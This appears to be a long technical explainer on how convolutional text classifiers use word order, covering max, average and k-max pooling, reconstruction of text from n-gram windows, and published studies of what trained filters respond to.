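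The worked example shows how a lost count can affect a review. The two filters gave *the acting was not very good* the pooled vector $(4.3, 2.3)$, and the classifier called it negative with a probability of about 0.85. If the review also says *the plot was very good*, and *plot* has the same vector as *acting*, the new window *was very good* scores 2.3 on both filters. Filter 1 already has a maximum of 4.3, and filter 2, the one for praise, already has 2.3 from *not very good*. The pooled vector and the probability therefore stay the same, even though half the review is now praise.

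Cutting the review down to *not very good* also leaves the pooled vector unchanged, because both filters have their highest activation on that window. Moving those words to the front, as in *not very good the acting was*, doesn't change it either.

*PointNet* (2016), a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes from unordered sets of points, also uses max pooling, and its theorem applies to text classifiers too. A pooled vector of $m$ numbers depends on at most $m$ elements of the input, since each number is the maximum for one filter and comes from a single element. Adding or removing other elements changes nothing, provided no added element exceeds a current maximum. A text CNN with Kim's 300 filters, of widths 3, 4 and 5, has 1,191 windows in a 400-word review, and at least 891 of them have no effect on the pooled vector. A 20-word sentence has only 51 windows, and each of them could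 supply the maximum for some filter.

### Average pooling

Averaging a filter's scores keeps information that the maximum discards. Suppose a diner comments on four dishes in turn, and two reviews read:

- *it was good it was bad it was bad it was good*
- *it was good it was good it was bad it was good*

The sets of bigrams are the same. One filter scores 1 for *was good* and another scores 1 for *was bad*, and both score 0 for everything else. Each review has eleven windows, which gives:

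| Pooling | Two good dishes, two bad | Three good dishes, one bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Average | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.27 and 0.09 |
| Maximum | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves the general version, for networks that combine the vectors of a node's neighbours in a graph. Neighbours have no order, so combining their vectors is the same problem as combining windows. If a suitable function is applied to each vector first, a sum can preserve which vectors are present and how many there are of each. An average preserves their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which vectors are present.

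The paper adds that an average is as good as a sum when elements rarely repeat. Few three-word windows repeat within a short sentence, but counts can still matter there because a filter responds to many similar windows. *Very good*, *really great* and *quite superb* might all score high on one filter, and max pooling keeps only the highest of the three scores.

Applying ReLU before or after max pooling gives the same result, but this isn't true of average pooling. An average of raw scores is almost a bag of words, like the sum in the simplified network that Du and colleagues analysed, because nearly every word passes through every slot of the filter. Applying ReLU to each window's score before averaging prevents this, because it sets negative scores to zero.

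Averaging also dilutes rare evidence. A window that scores 4.3 adds about 1.1 to the average in a text with four windows, but only 0.02 in a text with 200. If 4.3 is the highest score, max pooling returns 4.3 for both texts.

In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace found that average pooling did much worse than max pooling on TREC and on a set of customer reviews, and they stopped testing it after those two datasets. They averaged over stretches of 3 to 30 windows rather than over whole texts. Keeping each filter's top 5 to 20 scores in their original order also did worse than keeping only the highest, even though it preserves both counts and some order. Zhang and Wallace suggest that the location of an informative phrase may not matter for these tasks. But the larger pooled vectors give the final layer more weights to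 learn, so we can't tell from this result whether the extra information was useless or just hard to learn from.

### When the windows determine the whole text

The set of windows has no positions in it, but neighbouring windows overlap by $h-1$ words, and that is often enough to put them back in order. Shuffle the bigrams of the worked example:

*was not*, *very good*, *the acting*, *not very*, *acting was*

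No bigram ends in *the*, so the text must begin with *the acting*. The only bigram that begins with *acting* is *acting was*, the only one that begins with *was* is *was not*, and so on to *very good*.

The method works whenever no sequence of $h-1$ words occurs twice in the text. Each window then has at most one possible successor, and the first window is the only one whose opening $h-1$ words do not end another window. The windows can therefore be chained in only one order, so no other text has the same windows. No two-word sequence repeats in *the plot was good but the acting was bad*, so its seven three-word windows fix the order of all nine words, including words much further apart than the width of a filter.

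If some sequence of $h-1$ words does repeat, the set of windows never determines the text, because the words from its first occurrence up to its second can be repeated without adding a new window. For example, *The plot was good but the plot was good but the acting was bad* has the same bigrams as the shorter review. The set therefore determines the text exactly when no sequence of $h-1$ words repeats.

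Skiena and Sundaram (1995), in *Reconstructing Strings from Substrings*, studied the same question for DNA. One sequencing method uses a chip that detects which short fragments occur in a molecule, but not where or how often. At best, max pooling preserves the same information about a text. They treat each fragment as an arrow from its opening letters to its closing letters. Any route that uses every arrow at least once is a possible sequence, so the sequence is certain only when the arrows form a single path. They also show that knowing the sequence's length can settle some of the other cases, but max pooling doesn't preserve the length of a text.

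The more often short sequences repeat, the wider the windows need to be to determine the order. Fragments of 8 letters were enough to reconstruct 94 out of 100 DNA sequences of 200 letters, according to figures that Skiena and Sundaram cite. Proteins have an alphabet of 20 amino acids, and Hao, Xie and Zhang (2001), in *Compositional Representation of Protein Sequences and the Number of Eulerian Loops*, found that fragments of 5 amino acids, with the number of times each occurs, determined the overwhelming majority of the proteins in a large database. English has a far larger vocabulary, but a few words make up much of any text. Three-word windows probably determine the word order of most single sentences, but usually not that of a 400-word review, because it will usually repeat pairs like *of the* or *it was*.

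Gallé and Tealdi tried to rebuild Project Gutenberg books from their n-grams and n-gram counts, and measured the longest passages they could recover with certainty. Removing the rare n-grams did little to prevent reconstruction. Even less information can be enough when combined with knowledge of the language. Goldberg and Zhu recovered short documents from bags of words with high accuracy, using statistics on English five-word sequences to search for the most plausible order.

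These results describe what someone could work out from the windows, but a text CNN's final classifier receives only the $m$ pooled scores. In exact arithmetic, someone could nearly always identify the window a score came from, but the classifier is usually a single linear layer, which can't do that decoding.

The differences that survive pooling therefore depend on what the $m$ filters have learned to separate. If every filter of width 3 gives *plot* and *acting* the same slot scores, the network can't tell the two reviews apart, just as if it had only filters of width 2. Separating those two words would do little to help a network that has learned only to judge whether reviews are positive.

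Other differences in order are easier to catch. *The plot was weak but I loved it* and *I loved it but the plot was weak* suggest different verdicts, since the clause after *but* usually carries more weight. The window *was weak but* occurs only in the favourable review, so a width-3 filter for criticism followed by *but* would detect it. A text CNN can therefore learn something about the order of clauses from three words at their boundary.

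### Does the highest score mark the most important window?

Max pooling makes sense if a filter's highest-scoring window is the one that matters for the label. Madasu and Rao tested this in a CNN based on Kim's by replacing the highest score with the $n$-th highest. They varied $n$ on TREC, SST-2, MR, IMDB and a set of 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective. If higher scores meant more important windows, accuracy would fall as $n$ rises. It went up and down without a pattern on all five datasets, and they concluded that the size of a score has no apparent connection with its importance.

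The weight of this evidence depends on whether they trained a new network for each value of $n$, which the paper doesn't say. If they did, the filters could adapt to whichever score the pooling step passed on. The extreme case shows how completely. A filter's lowest score is the highest score of the same filter with its signs reversed, times $-1$:

$$\min_i F_{ij} = -\max_i\left(-F_{ij}\right)$$

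Without ReLU, a network that pools the lowest score can do everything an ordinary one can, by reversing the signs of its filters and final weights. ReLU breaks this exact symmetry, but Zhang and Wallace found that removing it changed accuracy little. Steady accuracy across retrained networks would show that training is flexible, but not that the n-grams max pooling selects in an ordinary text CNN are arbitrary.

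Madasu and Rao also measured how often max pooling selects each word. They used a CNN with width-1 filters, so each filter's maximum comes from a single word, and calculated the share of filters whose maximum came from each word in SST-2 sentences that the network had misclassified. In *it is also stupider*, nearly half of the maximums came from *is*. Almost none came from *disintegration* in a sentence about *rainy days and movies about the disintegration of families*.

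These examples are less damaging than they look. Madasu and Rao picked them from sentences the network misclassified, where poor choices are expected, and gave no comparable figures for sentences it classified correctly. A four-word sentence also has only four candidates, so even an uninformative word would be selected by a quarter of the filters on average. The share of filters that select a word also doesn't reflect how high the winning scores were or how much weight the final layer gave them.

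Max pooling selects each filter's highest-scoring window in every text, even when the text contains nothing like the pattern the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues therefore built their analysis around the distinction between deliberate and accidental selections. A selection is deliberate if the filter gave the window a high score, and accidental if the window was selected only because all the others scored even lower. They trained text CNNs with 10 or 50 filters on MR, Elec and Yelp Polarity, and set a threshold for each filter to separate the two.

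The procedure starts from the final layer. A filter belongs to the label to which that layer gives it the largest weight. Jacovi and colleagues then ran the network over a collection of texts and recorded, for each text, the filter's pooled score and whether the network's prediction matched the filter's label. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of matches among the texts that reach it:

$$\mathrm{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } p_j \ge t \text{ whose predicted label matches filter } j}{\text{number of texts with } p_j \ge t}$$

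They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a filter for the positive label has these pooled scores on six reviews:

| Pooled score | Predicted label | Purity if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | positive | 1.00 |
| 3.1 | positive | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | negative | 0.67 |
| 2.2 | positive | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | negative | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | negative | 0.50 |

The threshold is 2.2. The scores of 1.0 and 0.6 count as accidental, and the network replaces them with 0.

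On MR, this step removed about 44% of all pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on Elec were similar. One filter in the MR network lost 99.99% of its values, which effectively removed the filter without reducing accuracy.

A ten-filter network trained on Elec classified a review beginning *my [unknown word] fits perfectly* as positive. Six of the filters were associated with the negative label, but max pooling still selected a window for each of them, so some winners were accidental. The window ending in *fits perfectly* had the highest score for both a positive filter, where its slot scores added up to 4.12, and a negative filter, where they added up to only 0.92. Counting winners, as Madasu and Rao did, would treat the two results as equal.

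The thresholds come from the network's own predictions, to which each filter contributed, so some agreement between high scores and matching predictions is inevitable. The accuracy test avoids this circularity by using the true labels, but a pooled score affects the outcome in proportion to its size, so removing a filter's smallest scores should do the least harm in any case. Removing 44% of the values at random would have shown how much of the result comes from the thresholds and how much from having more filters than the task needs. The proportion discarded also depends on the size of the network. Jacovi and colleagues point out that with more filters, each one agrees less with the final decision, so more values must be discarded to reach the same purity.

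The findings conflict less than the conclusions because Madasu and Rao compared scores by rank within one text, while Jacovi and colleagues compared the sizes of one filter's winning scores across texts. A word like *is* can have the highest score for many filters and still matter very little, as we would expect if it won by accident.

Madasu and Rao's result conflicts with that of Jacovi and colleagues only if Madasu and Rao kept the trained weights fixed when they changed $n$. The final layer would then have received mostly scores from below the thresholds, and Jacovi and colleagues' evidence suggests that accuracy should have dropped steadily. Both groups used MR, so a difference in data can't explain the disagreement. It seems likelier that Madasu and Rao retrained after changing $n$, which would explain it. Max pooling also did much better than averaging in Zhang and Wallace's tests,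 which would be hard to explain if the choice of the highest score were arbitrary.

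## What trained filters respond to

The simplest way to find out what a filter has learned is to run it over many texts and list its highest-scoring windows. Kalchbrenner and colleagues did this for the 288 detectors of width 7 in the first layer of their film review network. Some detectors gave their highest scores to praise and others to criticism. One responded to *too*, with top windows such as *too dull and pretentious to be*, and another to *not* and *n't*. The top five windows of the *not* detector included both *n't have any huge laughs in its* and *n't stop me from enjoying much of*, so it detected negation in both criticism and praise. Other detectors responded to frames such as *as … as*, in which other words separate the two parts.

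A list of a filter's top windows shows only its strongest responses. Jacovi and colleagues examined every window that passed the filter's threshold, the score above which they counted a selection as deliberate.

### Several kinds of phrase in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues described each of these windows by its slot scores and then grouped windows with similar scores. They used mean shift, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. One filter of width 3 for the positive label, in a network trained on Yelp reviews, had two groups:

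| Share of windows | Typical scores in slots 1, 2 and 3 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 | *was super intriguing*, *am so grateful*, *also well worth* |
| 17% | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 | *go wrong bringing*, *go wrong pairing*, *go wrong when* |

The first group is praise with an intensifying adverb, and most of its score comes from the last slot. The second is *go wrong* followed by almost any word. Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly write this apparent complaint after *can't* or *won't*, and the filter relies on that habit. The filter gives the window *go wrong when* the same score in *you can't go wrong when you order the fish* as in *things go wrong when it gets busy*.

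The typical scores add up to 5.5 for the first group and 5.2 for the second, so the final classifier usually can't tell from the pooled score which group the phrase came from. This does no harm when the label is only positive or negative, since both groups are praise. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often respond to several groups of phrases, but they give no count, so it's hard to know how typical this filter is.

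Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that windows below the threshold still influence the classifier's decision. This is true in an unmodified network, so the two groups describe the filter's strong responses but omit the weak ones it also passes on.

### How a filter rejects negated phrases

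A slot can also count against a word. To find such cases, Jacovi and colleagues took a filter's highest-scoring windows and searched for low-scoring windows that differed from them by one word. These results come from a single filter in a network trained on Elec, the electronics reviews:

| Window | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *'m really pleased* | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.5 |
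| *is surprisingly good* | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| *am very satisfied* | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| *not very satisfied* | −2.6 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |
| *is probably good* | 2.3 | −1.66 | 2.8 | 3.44 |
| *'m really not* | 2.59 | 1.86 | −2.49 | 1.96 |
| *is not good* | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

*Not* lowers the score by 2.5 to 3.4, whichever slot it is in. By itself, that is close to a penalty that ignores word order, which a bag of words over the window could apply. But the filter still needs word order to reject negated praise, because of max pooling.

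Suppose a three-word filter gives *satisfied* 5.1 and *not* −3.4 in every slot, and all other words 0. In *I was not very satisfied with it*, the window *not very satisfied* scores 1.7, but the next window, *very satisfied with*, leaves out *not* and scores 5.1. Max pooling returns 5.1, as it would without *not* in the sentence. If *satisfied* instead scores 5.1 only in slot 3, and 0 in the other slots, then only the window ending in *satisfied* can reach 5.1. That window includes the two words before *satisfied*, so *not* lowers the maximum to 1.7.

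The Elec filter has this arrangement. In its top phrases, the approving word (*pleased*, *useful*, *good* or *satisfied*) always comes last. So word order affects the filter mainly through the position of the adjective, and much less through the position of *not*. A bow-convolution filter, which has the same weights in every slot, can't reject negated praise in this way.

The penalty affects only windows that contain *not*. If *not* comes three or more words before the adjective, as in *not at all that good*, it falls outside the window. If a review says that the sound is not good and the screen is surprisingly good, the filter's pooled score is still at least 9.42.

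### Word sequences that nobody writes

A filter adds up its slot scores, so taking the highest-scoring word for each slot gives its best possible input. For one Elec filter, these words are *saves*, *delight* and *invaluable*, which together score 9.0. The best three-word sequence that occurs in real text, *still working perfect*, scores 6.42. Averaged over all filters in the network, the best natural sequence scores about 30% below the best possible one.

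Part of this gap would appear even in a filter with random weights, because the best words for three separate slots will rarely occur side by side in any collection of texts. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence of what a filter learned in training.

In slot 3 of the same filter, *cm* scores 3.61, almost the same as *perfect* at 3.62. In slot 1, *crt* has the second-highest score in the vocabulary. Jacovi and colleagues explain that if *crt* rarely or never comes before other high-scoring words, max pooling will seldom select a window that starts with it. Windows that aren't selected have no effect on training, so nothing corrects the score, which is then essentially random.

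A filter that detects two kinds of phrase can also reach scores that no natural text produces, when its input combines the highest-scoring parts of both. In the Yelp filter, *go* and *wrong* score 3.97 and 4.12 in slots 1 and 2, while *intriguing* scores 5.84 in slot 3. The nonsense phrase *go wrong intriguing* would therefore score 13.9, compared with 10.0 for *was super intriguing*.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could mislead a trained network by inserting a few odd sequences of this kind, but they left the idea for future work. Shuffling a text's words also creates windows unlike any in the training data, and a filter's score for such a window may be partly accidental.

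### Phrases that never occurred in training

Because a filter adds up slot scores, it can also respond sensibly to natural phrases that did not occur in training. Johnson and Zhang trained a seq-convolution network with 1,000 filters of width 3 on Elec and looked at the filters with the largest weights in the final layer. In the training texts, one of the strongest filters for the positive label responded to *am extremely satisfied* and *is super fast*. They then searched the test texts for windows that scored high on such filters even though the whole phrase and at least one of its two-word sequences had not occurred in training. They found *am entirely satisfied*, *'m overall impressed*, *best hub ever* and *is monumentally frustrating*, among others.

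A bag of n-grams can't use these phrases as whole units, because what it learns about one n-gram doesn't carry over to others. It can still use the word *satisfied*, but the writer may be negating it. The bigram *am satisfied* would help, but writers often put an adverb between the two words.

Johnson and Zhang show this effect in a linear classifier, a support vector machine trained on the same reviews with words, bigrams and trigrams as features. Its 100 most heavily weighted features were mostly single words, with 28 bigrams and only four trigrams. A different weighting scheme, which scores each n-gram by how unevenly it occurs in positive and negative reviews, put 60 trigrams in the top 100, but it can only promote trigrams that occur in the training texts.

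A filter scores these phrases word by word. If *entirely* has a weight near zero in slot 2, *am entirely satisfied* scores nearly the same as it would with a familiar adverb. In this network, words outside the 30,000 most frequent have a vector of zeros, so an adverb that rare adds nothing, and the score depends only on the words around it.

A CNN's advantage over a bag of n-grams comes from sharing word weights between phrases, which doesn't require word order. Johnson and Zhang are therefore only partly right to conclude that a CNN can use word order where n-gram methods fail. A bow-convolution filter also gives *am entirely satisfied* a high score, because it adds the same weights for *am* and *satisfied*. Order is needed when the filter has to reject *am not satisfied* without accepting the next window. The published phrases are a small selection that fits a few patterns, and there is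 no figure for how many correct predictions depend on unseen phrases.

### How training changes the word vectors

Some of what a text CNN learns concerns single words. Madasu and Rao studied this with width-1 filters on SST-2, where, as described above, *killer* moved towards the words of praise. Such a layer with $m$ filters turns the vector $x$ of each word into a new vector of $m$ numbers,

$$x \longmapsto \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

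where each row of $W$ is one filter. The layer applies the same function to every word, so it can't move one word without also moving the words whose original vectors are close to it.

The other example is *pretty*, which reviewers use in both *pretty good* and *pretty bad*. It began nearer to the positive words, and after convolution it lay about equally far from the positive and negative groups. This fits the idea that the layer adapts the vectors to the task, but the evidence is a t-SNE plot. t-SNE shows high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together, and the distances it shows between separate groups are unreliable. The new position of *pretty* is therefore weaker evidence than the move of *killer* from one group to another.

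Kim measured a similar change directly. Kim's network with two sets of vectors kept one set fixed and adjusted the other during training on SST-2. These are the closest neighbours of three words in each set, measured by the angle between the vectors:

| Word | Neighbours in the fixed set | Neighbours in the adjusted set |
|---|---|---|
| *bad* | *good*, *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy* | *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy*, *stupid* |
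| *good* | *great*, *bad*, *terrific*, *decent* | *nice*, *decent*, *solid*, *terrific* |
| *n't* | *os*, *ca*, *ireland*, *wo* | *not*, *never*, *nothing*, *neither* |

These changes to the vectors of single words also help a filter use word order. Once *good* and *bad* have different vectors, a filter can more easily tell *not good* from *not bad*. When the vector for *n't* resembles that of *not*, a slot that penalises *not* also penalises *n't*, so the filter can respond to *isn't good* as it does to *is not good*.

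Wider filters re-map word embeddings in the same way, once for each slot. If training gives the slots similar weights, the layer only adapts the embeddings to the task and ignores word order. A text CNN can therefore do much better than a plain sum of embeddings without learning anything about order.

### Known triggers and misleading ones

People usually interpret a filter by reading its top windows and guessing what they have in common. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) could check such guesses. They labelled 28,386 posts about Covid-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo with a content-review tool from the company Baidu. The tool gives a censorship probability of 1 only if a post contains a blacklisted phrase, and it also returns the phrase.

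A text CNN with filters 5 and 7 characters wide reached an accuracy of 0.87, and its filters pointed to five of the most common blacklisted phrases. The filter with the largest final weight responded most to the name of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which in Chinese begins with the characters of the banned phrase "Wuhan virus". A linear classifier on n-grams found only three of the phrases.

The input in this study came from BERT, a pretrained transformer that gives a word a different vector in every sentence. A filter on top of BERT has no fixed score for each word and slot, so the same phrase can score high in one post and low in another. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm that the vectors encode the same context a reader notices.

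In their second experiment, they predicted whether companies answered consumer complaints on time, and they interpreted one filter as a detector of contractions such as *'ve* and *'m*. This pattern may mean very little, because the network's accuracy was 0.76, and always predicting a timely answer would have given 0.75.

Filters also respond to cues that happen to correlate with a label. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, trained text CNNs with 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4. They showed people a word cloud of each filter's top n-grams and asked which label it suggested. In a network that separated posts about Christianity from those about atheism, many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as *Keith* and *Schneider*. In clothing reviews, one filter responded to *my … year old* because parents often wrote it in favourable reviews.

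To test whether these readings were right, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off every filter whose label in the network disagreed with people's judgement and retrained the final layer. In the religion network, this removed about 14 of the 30 filters. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the original source, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. The filters that people rejected had helped mainly on posts from the original source.

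The pattern *my … year old* depends on word order, but that order has nothing to do with whether the customer liked the clothes. Shuffling those words could change the network's prediction without removing any evidence a person would use to judge the customer's opinion.

### Shuffling the filter weights

The slot scores show that some filters have learned an order. Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, tried to measure how much this order contributes to accuracy. They rearranged the weights of a network trained on IMDB film reviews and left the texts unchanged. The network's first layer had 32 filters of width 5, or 160 slots with 100 weights each. They copied this layer, rearranged its slots, froze it and retrained all the later layers from random weights. In another network, the frozen first layer had random weights.

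| First layer | Test accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 83.19% | |
| Slots shuffled within each filter | 81.37% | 1.82 |
| Slots shuffled across all filters | 78.45% | 4.74 |
| Random weights | 67.93% | 15.26 |

Marzban and Crick conclude that about 70% of what the layer contributes lies in the values of the weights and about 30% in their order. The 30% comes from the shuffle across filters, where the loss of 4.74 points is 31% of the 15.26 points that training the layer adds. But that shuffle also breaks up combinations of slots. If a filter responds to *not* and *good*, its two slots may end up in different filters, and then no order of words can combine them in one score. Shuffling within filters keeps the combinations and changes only the order. The loss there was 1.82 points, or 12% of the layer's contribution.

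Even that figure measures only how much better the learned arrangement suits English than an arbitrary one, not what the network would lose if it ignored order. Moving the slots inside a filter has the same effect as keeping the filter and rearranging the words of every window in one fixed way, so the shuffled filter is still sensitive to order, but to a different one. With slots 1 and 3 exchanged, the first filter of the worked example gives *good very not* 4.3 and *not very good* 0.3.

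Three features of the experiment make the losses smaller than they might be in an ordinary text CNN:

- The later layers trained again after the shuffle, so they could adapt to the rearranged filters.
- The network pooled over pairs of neighbouring windows and not over the whole text. Each unit in its second convolution layer could draw on 14 consecutive words, and the layer after that had separate weights for each of 59 positions. The network therefore had other ways to learn order.
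- Marzban and Crick removed stop words, the common words that many text-processing programs discard, using the toolkit NLTK. Its standard English list includes *not*, *no*, *nor*, *but*, *very* and *too*. They don't say that they changed the list, and if they didn't, *not good* became *good* before the network saw it.

The last point is the most serious because negation is the clearest use of order that Jacovi and colleagues found inside filters, and this network probably had no chance to learn it. The small loss is good evidence that the order of content words such as nouns and adjectives matters little on IMDB, but it is almost no evidence about whether the order of *not* and *good* matters.

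### Few words and unfamiliar phrases

Marzban and Crick also asked how many different words the network needs. They gave each word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance score, which adds up the sizes of all the products between its vector and the first layer's weights:

$$\mathrm{importance}(w) = \sum_{j}\sum_{r}\sum_{k} \left| x_{w,k}\, f^{(r)}_{j,k} \right|$$

The index $j$ runs over the filters, $r$ over the slots and $k$ over the 100 dimensions of the vectors. New networks were then trained on reviews from which all but certain words had been deleted.

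| Words kept | Number of words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.33% |
| The 5% with the highest importance | 1,169 | 84.42% |
| A random 5% | 1,169 | 64.29% |
| All except the most important 5% | 22,194 | 74.52% |

These networks also adjusted their embeddings, which is why the first figure is higher than 83.19%. With fixed embeddings, 234 words were enough for 78.16% and 117 words for 74.62%.

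The formula uses the filter weights only as one total for each dimension, so a word with large numbers in its vector gets a high score from almost any set of filters. Rare words often have vectors with small numbers, because training adjusts them less often, so the ranking may partly reflect word frequency. A random 5% of a vocabulary consists mostly of rare words, and deleting everything else leaves the reviews nearly empty. Keeping the most frequent 5% would have been a fairer comparison than keeping a random 5%.

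The result shows that a small vocabulary is enough for IMDB, but word order may still matter, because the 1,169 remaining words kept their original sequence and the network could use it.

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, made the opposite change. They kept the texts whole but arranged that the phrases most typical of each label in the training texts would not occur in the test texts. They did this in three steps:

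1. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word counts, on all the texts, and used it to pick the phrases of one to five words that were most typical of each label. For the film reviews they began with 1,500 phrases per label.
2. For each label, they drew a graph that linked every phrase to every text that contained it. Two texts that shared a phrase, directly or through a chain of other texts, belonged to the same connected group.
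3. The largest connected group became the training set and all the others became the test set. If the test set was too small, they repeated the procedure with fewer phrases.

They compared this split with an ordinary random one. The table gives test accuracy for IMDB and for abstracts of scientific papers in 127 subject categories. Deep Sets, a model that ignores word order, applies a small network to each word's embedding and then takes the maximum, much like a text CNN with filters of width 1.

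| Classifier | IMDB, random split | IMDB, no shared key phrases | Abstracts, random split | Abstracts, no shared key phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on n-grams | 90.5% | 80.6% | 65.2% | 40.6% |
| Deep Sets | 88.2% | 79.6% | 55.7% | 37.9% |
| Text CNN | 89.6% | 80.5% | 65.8% | 46.0% |
| LSTM | 90.6% | 81.9% | 65.0% | 45.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 91.4% | 83.1% | 67.8% | 46.5% |

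The text CNN lost 9.1 points on IMDB and 19.8 on the abstracts. Sachan and colleagues take drops like these as a sign that classifiers mostly detect key phrases and don't build up the meaning of a text from its parts. All the models, including the two LSTMs, lost about the same on IMDB, so that drop isn't specific to convolution.

However, the design doesn't separate the use of key words from the use of word order. Many of the phrases have several words. For example, the training reviews contained *great movie* and *good experience*, while the test reviews contained *movie is good* and *not a good*. Most single words still occurred in both sets, as Sachan and colleagues stress, so the test texts lacked familiar sequences as well as familiar words. A network that had learned short ordered patterns would lose accuracy, as would one that had memorised words.

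The test texts may also be harder for other reasons. A text that contains none of the chosen phrases has no links in the graph, so it would form its own group and end up in the test set. A random split would divide such texts proportionally between the training and test sets.

Sachan and colleagues also changed the training of the bidirectional LSTM so that it would rely less on the key phrases. In one version, they replaced a random word in each key phrase with a random vector, which raised accuracy on the harder IMDB split from 83.1% to 84.1%. In another, they dropped words more often when training was adjusting those words' embeddings more strongly, and accuracy reached 86.0%. At least some of the drop in accuracy therefore came from how the LSTM was originally trained, since the test reviews still contained evidence that the same network could learn to use.

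## Network designs that carry more word order to the classifier

A text CNN with one convolution layer and global max pooling gives the same output for any two texts that have the same set of windows. A designer can preserve more word order by keeping more than one score per filter, widening the windows, adding positions to the input, or passing the filter outputs to a recurrent network. Each method preserves different information about order, and few published comparisons measure the effect of order by itself.

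### k-max pooling

Kalchbrenner and colleagues introduced k-max pooling for sentences. It keeps each filter's $k$ highest scores in the order they occur in the text. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) gives an example with $k = 2$, in which the scores 3, 1, 5, 2 become 3, 5.

Take the review *the plot was good but the acting was bad*, and a filter of width 2 that adds 2 for *plot* in its second slot, 1 for *acting* in its second slot, and 0 for everything else. The eight windows, from *the plot* to *was bad*, score 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Global max pooling returns 2. With $k = 2$, k-max pooling picks out the 2 and the 1 and writes them in text order. The second row shows the review with *plot* and *acting* exchanged, which has the same bigrams:

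| Review | Window scores | Global max | 2-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the plot was good but the acting was bad* | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2, 1 |
| *the acting was good but the plot was bad* | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 2 |

Width-2 filters can't separate these reviews under global max pooling, but one such filter is enough with $k = 2$.

The pooled scores don't show where the windows were or how far apart they were. For example, putting *honestly* at the start of the first review leaves its output at 2, 1. The scores also preserve order only within a single filter. If one filter detects *plot* and another detects *acting*, each has its own list of two scores, and the lists don't show which filter's best window came first.

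Even when the order survives, a linear classifier may be unable to use it. Add a second filter that gives *good* 2 and *bad* 1 in its second slot, and consider all four ways of praising one thing and criticising the other:

| Review | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| plot good, then acting bad | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| acting good, then plot bad | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| plot bad, then acting good | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
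| acting bad, then plot good | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The outputs for the two reviews that praise the plot add up to 3, 3, 3, 3, and so do the outputs for the two that praise the acting, so no linear classifier can separate the two pairs. A single filter can't pass both *not good* and *very bad* while rejecting *not bad* and *very good* for the same reason. Adding a hidden layer before the output solves the problem, and so does using a width-3 filter for *plot was good*, even with global max pooling.

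Kalchbrenner and colleagues also put k-max pooling between convolution layers, with a $k$ that depends on the length of the sentence. In layer $l$ of a network with $L$ convolution layers, a sentence of $s$ words keeps

$$k_l = \max\left(k_{\mathrm{top}}, \left\lceil \frac{L-l}{L}\, s \right\rceil\right)$$

scores per filter, where $k_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the fixed number for the last layer. With three layers, $k_{\mathrm{top}} = 3$ and 18 words, the network keeps 12, then 6, then 3. Scores from distant phrases become neighbours in the shortened list, so a narrow filter in the next layer can combine them.

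On 1.6 million tweets labelled by their emoticons, this network reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for a neural bag of words and 78.8% for a plain text CNN. But it also had more layers and filters than the plain CNN, so the gain may not come from keeping the scores in order. On TREC it scored 93.0%, and Kim's text CNN, with global max pooling, later scored 93.6%. Johnson and Zhang ran the published code on the longer IMDB and Elec reviews, and the best error rates they got in 24 hours of training per configuration were 10.13% and 9.37%. Their own seq-convolution network, with one maximum per filter, got 8.39% and 7.64%. They presume that Kalchbrenner and colleagues' design suits short sentences better than whole documents.

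### Pooling over parts of the text

A network can also divide the text into stretches and pool each one separately. Johnson and Zhang fix the number of stretches and let their length vary with the text. For topic classification on RCV1, they tuned the network and settled on ten stretches with average pooling, applied to the output of a bow-convolution over 20-word regions. With 1,000 filters, the classifier receives 10,000 numbers, each measuring one filter's average response in one tenth of the story.

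Bow-convolution with several pooling regions keeps roughly where a topic comes up in a document but discards almost everything about the order of neighbouring words. Johnson and Zhang suggest that position helps with news because news stories tend to put the headline and the crucial sentences at the beginning. On news, the network's error rate was 9.33%, against 9.96% for seq-convolution and 10.59% for the best support vector machine on n-grams. Johnson and Zhang don't report the same network with a single pooling region, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from position. For sentiment, the same tuning procedure chose a single region with max pooling.

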